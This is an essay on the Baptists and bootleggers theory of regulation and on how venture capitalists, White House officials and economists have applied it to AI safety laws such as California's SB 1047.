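# The Baptists and bootleggers model applied to AI safety coalitions

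## What the Baptists and bootleggers model says

The Baptists and bootleggers model is an explanation of why some regulations pass and remain in force for decades. According to the model, such rules have two groups of supporters: people who want the rule on moral grounds, and businesses that expect to make money from it. Bruce Yandle, then an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, published the idea in 1983, and others have since applied it to air pollution, tobacco and health insurance. Since 2023, investors, economists and officials have applied it to AI, casting the people who campaign for safety laws as the Baptists and the largest AI companies as the bootleggers.

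The name comes from Sunday closing laws in the American South, which shut bars and liquor stores. Baptist churches campaigned for these laws because they thought it wrong to sell alcohol on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold untaxed liquor illegally, liked the laws because they closed legal competitors, so anyone who wanted to buy a drink on Sunday had to buy it from a bootlegger. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), mentions that regulators were happy too, because a law that closes every bar and liquor store is easy to administer.

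Neither term is literal in the model. A Baptist is anyone who backs a rule for moral or public-interest reasons, religious or not. A bootlegger, as Yandle and Smith define the term in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2014), is a party that takes political action in pursuit of economic gain, and it need not break any law. (The Smith here is Adam Smith, Yandle's grandson and a fellow economist.)

Yandle's idea grew out of his work at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a White House body that he joined in 1976. There he reviewed rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and other departments were proposing. He had believed that regulators imposed needless costs because they knew too little economics, but he found that many of them knew quite a lot. He also found that the companies that would have to pay for the rules did not always oppose them, and some feared that he and his colleagues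 would get rid of the rules. Yandle's explanation was that firms want protection from competition and new technology, and that a carefully designed rule can provide it. A firm can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more or keeps new rivals out. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

### What Yandle added to the theory of capture

Yandle was working within public choice, the branch of economics that treats voters, politicians, officials and lobbyists as people pursuing their own aims. Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, describes earlier theories of regulation in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018). An older theory held that governments regulate to correct market failures such as pollution and monopoly. It did not explain how the right rules would come about, and many actual rules looked like favours to an industry.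 In the 1960s political scientists and economists instead proposed the theory of regulatory capture, which holds that industries gain control of their regulators. This accounted for the favours, but not for the many rules that do nothing for the industry they govern. It also could not explain who would do the capturing, or why.

In 1971, George Stigler described regulation as something that politicians supply and interest groups demand. A group can use the government's coercive power to take money from other people, and legislators who want to keep their seats will trade that power for political support. Small groups with a lot at stake should therefore beat large groups whose members each lose a little. Sam Peltzman amended the theory in 1976 by pointing out that politicians have to balance the demands they face, so no single interest gets everything it asks for.

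Dudley notes that Stigler left two things unexplained: why groups that want other people's money get it through clumsy rules when a cash payment would cost everyone less, and why politicians who serve a small group talk constantly about the public interest. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) offers his theory as a "footnote" to Stigler and Peltzman that addresses the second. Few politicians could defend a law that raises prices to enrich one industry, but many can defend a law that protects the Sabbath or clean air. If that law also enriches an industry, the industry will be grateful at election time. In Yandle's view, moral argument alone is not enough either. Campaigners bring public sympathy, but bootleggers are also needed to "grease the political machinery" with part of what they expect to earn.

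McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel (2019), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking*, draw this argument as a supply and demand diagram. (Rent seeking means spending money to win profits through politics.) The supply curve gives the political cost of delivering each extra unit of regulation. Without a moral story that cost is high, because voters who notice an undisguised transfer to an industry may punish everyone involved. A moral story lowers the cost, which shifts the supply curve outward. It also makes firms more willing to ask for regulation, since they run less risk of a scandal. The political market then produces more regulation than money alone could have bought.

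Yandle used the same reasoning to explain why such rules are hard to repeal. A regulation results from a hard-won political bargain, and both parties to that bargain will defend it. He expected reform mainly when something outside the bargain changed, as when microwave and satellite links weakened the case for AT&T's telephone monopoly.

### Why the details matter more than the aim

Baptists might well support a law against drinking alcohol on Sundays, rather than selling it, but bootleggers would not, because they would lose their customers. Yandle uses this example to make probably the model's most useful point: the two groups agree on a particular clause, and their agreement can vanish if a legislator rewrites the clause while keeping its purpose.

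A search for bootleggers should start with the technical provisions. Yandle's clues include specification standards, which tell firms what equipment to use, and stricter requirements for new plants than for old ones. Grandfather clauses, which exempt existing firms, are another clue. A performance standard instead sets a result and lets each firm find the cheapest way to reach it, which rewards efficient firms, including newcomers. An emissions tax also rewards efficient firms, and Yandle asks whether anyone can think of a firm that has lobbied for more taxes.

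His main example is the scrubber rule of 1977. A scrubber removes sulfur from a power station's exhaust. Coal from the western United States is low in sulfur, so a power company could have cut its emissions by buying western coal. But when Congress amended the Clean Air Act, it required a scrubber at every new coal-fired plant, whatever coal the plant burned. Once a company had to pay for the scrubber anyway, low-sulfur coal lost much of its advantage. Producers of high-sulfur coal in the east welcomed the rule, as did most environmental groups. It was bad for western miners and electricity customers, and in some cases for people who wanted cleaner air. Because the rule applied only to new plants, it also gave the owners of old ones a cost advantage over anyone who wanted to build.

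The northern spotted owl case is different because the rule simply cut output. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulators put millions of acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest off limits to logging to protect the bird. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company with large forests of its own, had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres. But its competitors, who depended on federal land, lost access to more than five million acres, and the price of lumber rose sharply. Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, 81 percent more than a year before. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Yandle relies on, the company employed wildlife biologists to look for owl habitat, though not on its own timberland.

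The owl story is weaker evidence than the scrubber story. It shows that Weyerhaeuser profited from the restrictions and took some interest in extending them. But courts and environmental campaigners had set the restrictions in motion, and Yandle does not show that Weyerhaeuser's support was needed.

### Four ways the two groups can work together

The model does not require a conspiracy. In his Independent Institute review of the 2014 book, Art Carden stresses that Smith and Yandle do not propose that literal Baptists and bootleggers worked together, only that both supported the same policy. The book sorts the possible relations between the two groups into four patterns.

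In the covert pattern, the bootleggers make the moral argument themselves. Yandle's 1999 article gives the example of a subsidy of 5.4 cents a gallon for corn ethanol, which survived attacks by congressmen from oil states. While the subsidy was under attack, the corn growers' association, which had not been known for its interest in the climate, celebrated Earth Day 1998 by praising ethanol's effect on global warming.

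Sunday closing laws fit the noncooperative pattern, in which each group pursues the same rule separately. In the cooperative pattern, the bootleggers support the Baptists directly, with money or other help. The economist J. F. Shogren modelled in 1990 why paying them can be worthwhile. Dudley watched a version of this in the 1980s, when the Hazardous Waste Treatment Council, a lobby for companies that treated waste, joined an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, in suing the EPA for declining to list used oil as hazardous. The Council also sought and won an absolute ban on putting untreated hazardous waste in landfills. A standard based on risk would have let some of that waste go untreated, which would have meant less business for the Council's members.

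In the coordinated pattern, politicians are in charge. According to Carolina Journal's *Bootleggers, Baptists cause economic losses*, another review of the book, Smith and Yandle's main example is the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. They argue that President Obama kept reshaping the bill to win over business interests while criticising big health companies in public. They add that vague reform goals help bootleggers by leaving more room to fill in the details.

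### Five predictions

Yandle never set out a list of predictions, but his two articles imply at least five that someone could check against a new case.

- P1: Some of the firms that a rule would regulate support it. Yandle met such firms in Washington. The Sunday story is a poor guide on this point, since the closing laws bound the legal bars and the bootlegger stood outside them. Weyerhaeuser, which gave up some of its own logging, is closer.
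- P2: These firms press for details that burden entrants, such as licences, specification standards and exemptions for existing firms. Yandle's examples of the first are drug companies with approved products, which benefit when consumer groups defend a slow approval process, and the holders of permits to sell insecticides. A firm that lobbies for a performance standard or a tax is not acting like a bootlegger.
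- P3: They want limits on their competitors and not on the whole trade, unless a limit on output hurts their rivals more than it hurts them.
- P4: Rules with both kinds of backer pass and last. Rules with only one kind fail.
- P5: Both kinds of backer prefer one national statute to many state rules, and the Baptists help to police it. Campaigners would sooner lobby Congress once than fifty state capitols. Firms that sell nationwide gain from a uniform rule that keeps entrants out everywhere, and Smith and Yandle think that handing regulation back to the states would raise bootleggers' costs. As for policing, an environmental group can sue over a technical violation of a statute more easily than it can prove damage in court, and each such suit also protects the firms that the statute favours.

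P4 is the boldest of these, and most of the evidence about the model bears on it.

### How well the evidence supports the model

The closest thing to a literal test of the model comes from Arkansas, where counties vote on whether to allow alcohol sales. The Baptists are churches in dry counties, and the bootleggers are liquor stores just across the county line, which would lose customers if the dry county allowed sales. The economist Jeremy Horpedahl used the campaigns' required financial disclosures to trace who had paid for what, first in a *Public Choice* article, *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, and then in the Cato Institute's *Not So Unlikely Coalitions* (2021).

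Whether Sharp County stayed dry depended, in effect, on whether liquor stores joined the churches in opposing legal alcohol sales. In 2008 a church committee raised about $18,000 to keep the county dry, and a second committee, funded by liquor stores in nearby counties and distributors in Missouri, raised about $56,000. The two committees spent almost all of the money on legal fees, and the courts threw out enough petition signatures to keep the question off the ballot. In 2012 the stores did not take part, and Horpedahl could not establish why. The churches raised about $11,000, spent most of it on advertising and lost. Horpedahl counts eleven counties that legalised sales from 2006 onward, and in ten of them the liquor stores had formed no group or had raised little money.

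Churches on their own usually lost, which is good evidence for half of P4. The other half, that money fails without morals, is barely tested, since Horpedahl describes no county where liquor stores fought without a church on their side. Also, the winning method was litigation, which takes money but no moral appeal. In the eleventh county, Saline, the liquor stores raised $157,500 and lost to a campaign with more than $700,000, most of it from Walmart. One could read the whole record as showing that the richer side tends to win. And these were fights to *keep* an old ban, so they are evidence about whether rules last, with little bearing on how rules get passed.

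McLaughlin and colleagues tested the model statistically. They reasoned that if moral cover makes lobbying more effective, lobbying should do more for social regulation, which covers health, safety and the environment, than for economic regulation of things like prices and market entry. They matched the lobbying and campaign spending of 29 industries between 1998 and 2012 with a measure of how many federal restrictions applied to each industry. The elasticity, meaning the percentage change in regulation associated with a one percent change in lobbying, was 0.18 to 0.22 higher for social regulation. If an industry's cumulative lobbying grew by 10 percent, social regulation was about 2 percent larger relative to economic regulation a year later. For campaign contributions, the difference in elasticity was only 0.04 to 0.05.

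The result fits the model, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. In the fullest version of the regression, lobbying was associated with slightly more social regulation (an elasticity of about +0.09) and with less economic regulation (about −0.13), so the second association accounts for more than half of the gap between the two. The causation may also run backwards, because firms lobby against rules as well as for them, and the threat of a rule prompts lobbying. McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had no independent source of variation in lobbying to rule it out. The study also doesn't measure the Baptists directly, and uses the label "social" as a rough proxy for them. For example, it counts the National Indian Gaming Commission as an economic regulator, although gambling attracts about as much moral campaigning as any trade in America.

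Some laws contradict P4 outright. Smith and Yandle write that moral appeals without hidden financial beneficiaries are "like a sailboat without a breeze". Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* offers a counterexample in laws against price gouging after natural disasters. Local merchants have little reason to want these laws, which hold down their own prices too, and no organised moral campaign is needed to pass them. Politicians pass them because they know voters detest gougers. Lee's broader complaint is that voters barely figure in the model except as people whom bootleggers fool.

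The bank bailout of 2008 is a counterexample of the opposite kind. Congress passed it, although Smith and Yandle themselves call it "a bootlegger without a Baptist". They also describe a coalition that had both parts and lost, in which brewers and Methodists in late nineteenth-century London tried to suppress the Salvation Army's street marches. A defender can fairly say that Yandle's claim was about durable social regulation, which a one-off bailout is not, but that reply does not cover price gouging. P4 holds as a tendency but not as a law, since exceptions are easy to find.

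Carden is not convinced that the bailout lacked Baptists. He recalls criticising it before a group of retired people, several of whom objected that they had neither the time nor the savings to sit out a recession, and he suggests that sentiments like theirs may have played the part. He may be right, but the ease of finding a Baptist is the most serious problem with the model. Almost every law makes somebody richer and has a moral defence, so almost any law can fit. The covert pattern makes the problem worse, because if a company can be its own Baptist, any company that can publicise a moral argument has one. Yandle counted this ease in the theory's favour, writing in 1999 that bootleggers and Baptists "seem to come out of the woodwork" once one knows the theory. His colleagues were warier. In a tribute printed in Boudreaux and Meiners's *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020), Richard McKenzie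 remembers that people at the coffee table where Yandle first aired the idea kept asking what was wrong with it, since it seemed "too neat and settled".

Boudreaux and Meiners reported that the theory had collected more than 5,000 references. Most of the support is still a collection of cases that writers chose because they fit, and much of it comes from institutions that favour lighter regulation, such as the Cato Institute and the Mercatus Center. Even the Baptists went largely unexamined for a long time. In *Baptists?*, Zywicki (2002) complained that economists had modelled the self-interest of firms in detail but had no workable model of self-interest among environmental groups, and had not tested whether those groups behaved as their public-interest image would suggest. No one has systematically tested the whole model by taking a broad sample of proposed laws, including those that failed,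 and recording who backed each one. To test it fairly on a single issue, researchers have to identify in advance which firms stand to gain, and then compare what those firms asked for with what ended up in the law.

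## How venture capitalists apply the model to AI safety

Investors took their version of the model from *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Most of the essay argues that AI will do enormous good and that the fear of it is a moral panic. In one short section, Andreessen says the panic is being spread by Baptists and bootleggers. His example is national Prohibition in the 1920s, whereas Yandle had used Sunday closing laws.

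In his telling, the Baptists are people who believe that AI could end human existence. He thinks they are wrong but doesn't doubt that they mean it, and says they would pass a polygraph test. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money behind regulatory barriers. Those barriers, he predicts, would create "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from start-ups and from open-source software. (He adds that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers because they draw salaries for sounding the alarm, which is a separate charge.)

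Andreessen did not name any company as a bootlegger. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) reports that an a16z spokesperson declined to give examples when asked which companies he meant. Readers could easily think of OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed to the US Senate a few weeks earlier that powerful models be licensed.

Andreessen also makes a stronger claim than Yandle did. In Yandle's account, both groups wanted the bars closed on Sundays, and the bars did close. Andreessen writes that the bootleggers win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive, so the law ends up protecting the big firms and the reformers wonder what went wrong. To support this, he has to show that a rule would fail at its public purpose as well as enrich somebody.

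### The argument at its strongest

The economic argument is mainly about the fixed cost of compliance. In a podcast that Confino reported on in July 2023, Andreessen said that big companies want a business in which nobody can compete without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people", former officials on the payroll and long compliance checklists. Suppose a law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of the budget of a lab that spends $5 billion a year, but a quarter of the budget of a start-up that spends $20 million, so the lab might reasonably decide that weaker competition is worth the cost.

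Andreessen thinks open source makes the problem worse. A company that sells access to its model can monitor its customers and cut some of them off, but a developer who publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot. A rule that holds developers responsible for what users do later is therefore tolerable for the company but close to a ban on open-weight models. It would also remove a free competitor to the company's paid product.

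Neither point depends on anyone being a hypocrite. Even if every lab chief were sincerely worried, the fixed costs would still fall hardest on small firms. Andreessen also allows that the Baptists may be right about the danger, and says that bootleggers use them as cover even then. He also had to explain why these companies were asking for regulation, when companies normally fight it. He compared their request to inviting the wolf into the henhouse.

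Although Andreessen warns of a cartel, he would let the big AI companies build as fast as they can, as long as the government doesn't shield them from competition. Start-ups would get the same freedom and no subsidies, and open source would face no regulatory barriers. For crimes committed with AI, he would rely on existing criminal law and on defensive uses of the technology.

The bootlegger argument has a gap, which Andreessen partly acknowledges when he writes that impugning people's motives isn't enough. If AI could cause a catastrophe, a rule that prevented it and also enriched OpenAI might well be worth having. Andreessen separately argues that the danger is imaginary, because AI is mathematics and code with no goals of its own. His opposition to safety rules depends on that claim at least as much as on the bootlegger argument. Someone who rejects that claim could accept everything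 he says about compliance costs and conclude only that legislators should draft the rules carefully.

### Does the Dodd-Frank Act support the analogy?

Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis, as a precedent. Reformers wanted to end the problem of "too big to fail" banks. According to Andreessen, the big banks took over the process and are now "much, much larger". Collin McCune, who leads a16z's work with government, repeated the example two years later in *The Precautionary Empire* (2025). He added that more than a thousand community banks had closed since the law passed, because only the largest firms could afford the lawyers.

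The figures are broadly right. JPMorgan Chase had assets of about $2.1 trillion at the end of 2010 and $3.7 trillion at the end of 2022. But the US economy grew by roughly 70 percent in dollar terms over that period, so JPMorgan about kept pace. Bank of America went from about $2.3 trillion to $3.1 trillion and Citigroup from $1.9 trillion to $2.4 trillion, so both shrank relative to the economy. The big banks survived and remained dominant, but they did not grow in the way the essay implies.

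McCune's number for small banks is, if anything, too low. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, counted about 7,700 banks and savings institutions at the end of 2010 and about 4,700 at the end of 2022. Most of those that disappeared had merged with other banks. But the decline was under way long before Dodd-Frank, which weakens the analogy. The agency counted about 18,000 institutions in 1984, so the number fell by a little over 3 percent a year in the quarter-century before the law, as states and Congress let banks expand across local and state lines, and by about 4 percent a year afterwards. The law may explain some of the difference between those two rates, but not the long-term decline.

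New banks are a closer parallel to AI start-ups, but their record gives Andreessen's argument at most limited support. Investors founded more than a hundred banks in a typical year before the financial crisis and almost none afterwards. In 2014 Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used data on bank entry since 1976 to estimate that at least 75 percent of the fall would have happened with no change in regulation. They attributed this part of the fall to a weak economy and low interest rates, which had made new banks unprofitable. Regulation may still have kept some entrants out.

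The bootleggers are harder to identify, because large banks and their trade groups lobbied against much of Dodd-Frank, while under the model they should have lobbied for it. The law also reserved its strictest supervision for banks with more than $50 billion in assets, a threshold Congress later raised to $250 billion for most purposes. Dodd-Frank is decent evidence that a complicated law burdens small firms more, even when it is written to spare them, but it is poor evidence that the biggest firms wanted the law in order to shut out rivals. Andreessen and McCune both infer that motive from the order of events.

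### The cast changes

In 2024, venture capitalists applied the argument to California's SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to report their safety measures to a state agency, and could have been liable for a catastrophe if they had neglected good practice. Martin Casado, the a16z partner who leads much of its AI investing, campaigned against the bill. He explained why in Aarthi and Sriram's *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, an interview released as the bill passed the state Assembly. One of the hosts, Sriram Krishnan, was then also a partner at a16z.

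When the other host, Aarthi Ramamurthy, asked who was funding the bill, Casado called it "the classic Baptist and Bootleggers that Marc likes to talk about". His Baptists were rich donors, and he named Eric Schmidt, Dustin Moskovitz, Reid Hoffman and Jaan Tallinn. He thought they "really believe". He traced their beliefs to *Superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published years before ChatGPT came out, and said some of their money had reached the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit behind the bill. When he turned to the bootleggers, he brought up Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, rather than a company. Within a minute he conceded that Wiener probably believed in regulating AI too.

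In the first real test, a leading opponent of the bill identified many Baptists but no firm that stood to profit. He expected the bill to hurt Meta, the big company he did discuss, because the uncertain liability would discourage it from releasing open models.

Casado was more persuasive about the details. Krishnan asked him why a start-up should care about the bill if it applied only above $100 million. Casado replied that $100 million was not much in AI, and that he worked with several private companies that planned training runs of that size. He called this answer "fairly biased". He also said that nobody knew whether the figure meant a single run or several years of work on one model, and that start-ups depend on open models from companies as large as Meta. By reading the provisions this closely, as Yandle advised, we can learn who might have lost from SB 1047, but not who wanted that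 outcome.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Three months later, Casado again warned of regulatory capture in *a16z partner Martin Casado: Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst* (2024), this time without using the Baptists and bootleggers model. He described a debate crowded with "well-funded organizations concerned with existential risk" and proposed that governments write new rules only for marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

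The firm was meanwhile arguing on behalf of "Little Tech", its name for start-ups and small technology companies. Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, set out the programme's main principle in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*: governments should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. Perault was also concerned about SB 813, another California bill, which offered developers some protection from lawsuits if they opted into an oversight scheme. If joining was expensive, only the largest companies could afford the protection. The host, Nathan Labenz, who disagrees with a16z about much of AI safety, thought this concern worth raising with the bill's supporters. It is probably the campaign's best use of Yandle's reasoning, because Perault identifies a particular clause, the advantage it offers and the firms that could pay for it.

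McCune's 2025 essay returned to the explicit model, but applied it to a network of advocacy groups instead of the chief executives of 2023. He wrote that these groups take money from "large philanthropic networks and legacy corporations that benefit from stifling competition", and that they contain both idealists and opportunists, the latter of whom know they are protecting market share. He named no corporation, and no donor whose investments would gain.

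A researcher testing the model can check P1, that some regulated firms support the rule, against lobbying records. A philanthropist isn't a regulated firm and is a bootlegger only if the donations serve economic gain, so calling one a bootlegger requires evidence of a shareholding or a business that would benefit. Without that evidence, a large grant to a safety group could just as well come from a sincere Baptist. McCune also overstated what SB 1047 would have done when he wrote that it proposed "banning open source". Casado had described reporting duties and liability that might make companies reluctant to publish their models.

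### The argument reaches the White House

Andreessen's account of meeting senior Biden officials would, if accurate, be the best evidence for his claim about a cartel. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reported that he told the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024 that he had met the officials that May and come away "very scared". In the longer extract printed by Mind Matters, he said they told him that AI would be "a function of two or three large companies" under direct government control, and that there would be no start-ups. The plan he described is a government-protected cartel, and his wording is close to that of the 2023 essay.

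Altman denied the story when Weiss asked him about it. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reports him saying that he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and that nobody had proposed anything of the kind. His denial carries limited weight, since OpenAI would presumably have been one of the two or three companies. A milder version came from a16z itself. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes a July 2024 podcast in which the firm's founders complained that the White House thought start-ups would not be important and that only a few companies could field big models. That is a forecast about the cost of training, and an official could hold it without wanting to forbid anyone from competing. If both accounts describe the same meetings, officials may have made a prediction that Andreessen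 heard, or later remembered, as a threat.

After Donald Trump took office in 2025, people who had made these arguments as investors began making policy. Krishnan joined the administration, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. On 14 October 2025, Sacks replied on X to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks wrote that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups. Dave Lee's *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025) quotes the post in full.

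Sacks did not use Yandle's terms, but his charge fits the covert pattern because it cast one company as both Baptist and bootlegger and left out the safety groups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Hoffman, one of Casado's Baptists, defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks's accusation is easier to check than McCune's because it names a firm, and Anthropic's proposals and the laws it has supported are largely public.

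Sacks connected the two stories in March 2026. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, reported that he endorsed Andreessen's account of the Biden meetings and said that the officials responsible had since gone to work for Anthropic. But he did not judge every Anthropic warning by the company's motives. A month later, after Sacks had left the post of czar, the company warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO* quotes him asking whether this was more of Anthropic's "Chicken Little routine" and concluding that the cyber risk was "more on the real side".

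By September 2026 the dispute was about whether the labs should slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks told both companies to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return. Sacks wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline AI developers. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) attacked the idea of suspending antitrust law for the labs as a way to "form a cartel", using Andreessen's word in something close to its legal sense.

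Investors who fear that regulation will create a cartel disagree about which rules would do so. Sacks prefers liability to an approval system, which partly fits the model because liability lets newcomers enter the market without approval and pay for any harm they cause. But liability was also half of SB 1047, and Casado had objected that unclear liability rules would scare companies away from open models.

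People in Washington still listened to the argument. *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News, 2026) called Sacks a top Trump adviser on AI and quoted him as saying that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic". *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) named the president's approach after *All-In*, the podcast Sacks hosts with other technology investors.

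### What a16z stood to gain

Andreessen Horowitz profits when the companies it owns shares in become more valuable, and many of them are the start-ups that its partners say regulation would crush. TechCrunch lists xAI, Mistral and Character.AI among its AI investments. Mistral publishes open-weight models, so rules against releasing them would hurt it directly. When Andreessen wrote the 2023 essay, he was also on the board of Meta, which was giving away its Llama models. Casado's unnamed companies with $100 million training runs would have come under SB 1047. The firm also funds a political programme, which McCune says it built to defend start-ups against entrenched interests.

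These interests don't make the argument about compliance costs any less sound, and a16z's partners have been fairly open about them. Perault said that the firm's policy agenda follows from its economics. An a16z fund runs for ten years, and he said the firm does not want AI to go unregulated because a boom that ended in a wave of harms and a market crash would ruin the fund's returns. The firm's investments also give it conflicting interests. It has a stake in xAI, which trains its own large models, so if a law did protect a handful of big developers, a16z could own part of one of them.

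## How economists apply the model to AI regulation

Yandle applied the model to AI a year after Andreessen did. His article *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, in the June 2024 issue of the libertarian magazine Reason, described Sam Altman, who had asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful AI systems, as both Baptist and bootlegger.

Altman qualifies as a Baptist because his appeal rested on protecting a people and its way of life. He had also signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yandle writes that the appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?" But Altman is also a potential bootlegger, since a company that helps set the standards gets a head start on everyone who has to meet them later. Yandle adds Microsoft, whose president compared an AI licence to a driving licence, and Google, whose chief executive called AI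 "too important not to regulate".

This is the covert pattern from the 2014 book, in which the bootlegger makes the moral argument himself. The claim is hard to refute because the same testimony serves as evidence for both roles. Yandle's older method was more demanding because he had to find the clause that shut competitors out, such as the scrubber requirement of 1977. Congress had passed no AI safety law for him to examine in 2024, so he relied on executives' public statements. In the statement he cites from Google, the company asked for regulation across many agencies rather than licences.

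Yandle finds a precedent for AI licensing in the history of printing. Altman had told the senators that AI was a "printing press moment". Yandle replies that Elizabeth I responded to the printing press by giving transferable printing rights to a member of the printers' guild, because she wanted to control and censor what people printed. The comparison is loose, because Elizabeth's grant named its beneficiary, while any company that met the standard could get an AI licence. The two would have the same effect only if newcomers could not meet the standard. Yandle also takes some comfort from the precedent, since the controls on printing eventually failed and he expects controls on AI to fail too.

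### Why Yandle would rather have old-fashioned rules

The more original part of the article is Yandle's forecast that easy access to information, which AI itself provides, will let officials replace command-and-control regulation with ongoing governance. Under the command-and-control rules he studied in the 1970s, an agency spent years on studies and hearings, then issued fixed requirements and punished violations. By the time the final rule appeared, the problem had often changed. Yandle expects AI companies, citizen groups, scientists and officials to meet continuously to steer the technology, and he gives the European Union's new AI Office as an example. Baptists and bootleggers, who once had no need to meet, will in his view "sit together in the open".

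Yandle has long criticized command-and-control rules, but he thinks continuous governance, a more flexible alternative, would be worse. Under a fixed rule, even a clumsy one, a company can compete within the limits without talking to its rivals. Continuous governance obliges it to cooperate with them. One tool is the sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies try out new products alongside regulators. Yandle expects members to learn there what their competitors are developing, and a company that expects rivals to see its next product has less to gain from inventing it. In his account, the members start to behave like a cartel and radically new products never reach consumers. Major advances then come only from countries and companies that refuse to take part.

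He concedes that sandboxes have some benefits and that command-and-control rules have their own problems. His account of sandboxes is still the weakest step in his argument. Under the EU's AI Act, a company joins a sandbox voluntarily and agrees on a plan with a national authority, which must protect the company's trade secrets. Rivals have no role in that process, or in the release controls that the US government introduced in 2026, which give officials early access to new models.

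Better evidence for the forecast comes from the labs' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, which announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites that agreement as a good sign. Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, where Yandle also has a post, wants labs to share safety research through an intermediary because direct exchanges could break antitrust law. Two writers from the same tradition therefore disagree about whether rival labs pooling information is a cartel forming or a safety measure. It matters whether the labs share only warnings about dangers or also their product plans.

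The forecast is also in some tension with Yandle's original theory. In 1983 he argued that firms value regulation because it lasts. Protection is much less secure when officials can revise the terms every month, so a lab might reasonably pay less for it.

### Capture as a reason to hold off

Few of the economists and lawyers who share Yandle's suspicion use his terms. The clearest exception is an essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. It describes safety advocates as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers, but acknowledges that company staff may share the advocates' fears.

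R Street suggests that an AI company may want regulation because it hopes to avoid harsher rules by joining in early, or because competition is reducing its profits. R Street thinks the second reason is more likely. The lead has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by roughly 80 percent since 2023. This explains the motive well, but R Street names no company that lobbied for a barrier and no clause that such a company obtained. The two motives would also lead companies to seek different laws, since a company that wants to avoid harsh rules will ask for weak ones, which do little to keep competitors out.

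R Street's preferred remedy is private ordering, in which competing private bodies write and enforce the rules and lose business if users stop trusting them. R Street offers insurers and credit-rating agencies as models. Credit-rating agencies are a poor choice because, before 2008, banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that failed. R Street also points to the Partnership on AI, a voluntary standard-setting body whose founders include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook. If incumbents shape public rules to suit themselves, they can presumably do the same with the rules of an organization they founded.

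The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* also names the model, but only in one sentence, as something that the AI debate illustrates. Its argument rests on "permissionless innovation", a principle promoted by R Street analyst Adam Thierer, under which governments respond to actual harms but not theoretical ones. Thierer's explanation of capture is simpler than Yandle's and doesn't require moral advocates, the "Baptists" of the model. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports his point that AI incumbents often write regulation because legislators who lack expertise turn to the companies that have it.

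John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, takes the position closest to Andreessen's. In *Cochrane's Law*, Sooran reprints long passages from an essay in which Cochrane writes that Big Tech is using "AI safety fear" to squash open source and start-ups. Cochrane bases his argument on regulatory capture in general, citing Stigler and the public choice economist James Buchanan, and concludes that governments should regulate AI only once they have experience of the harm it does. He says that nobody has ever foreseen the social effects of a major technology, and that a safety regulator in 1910 could not have written the rules for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprinted his conclusion, though Eugene Volokh, his Hoover colleague, wrote there that he was somewhat more worried.

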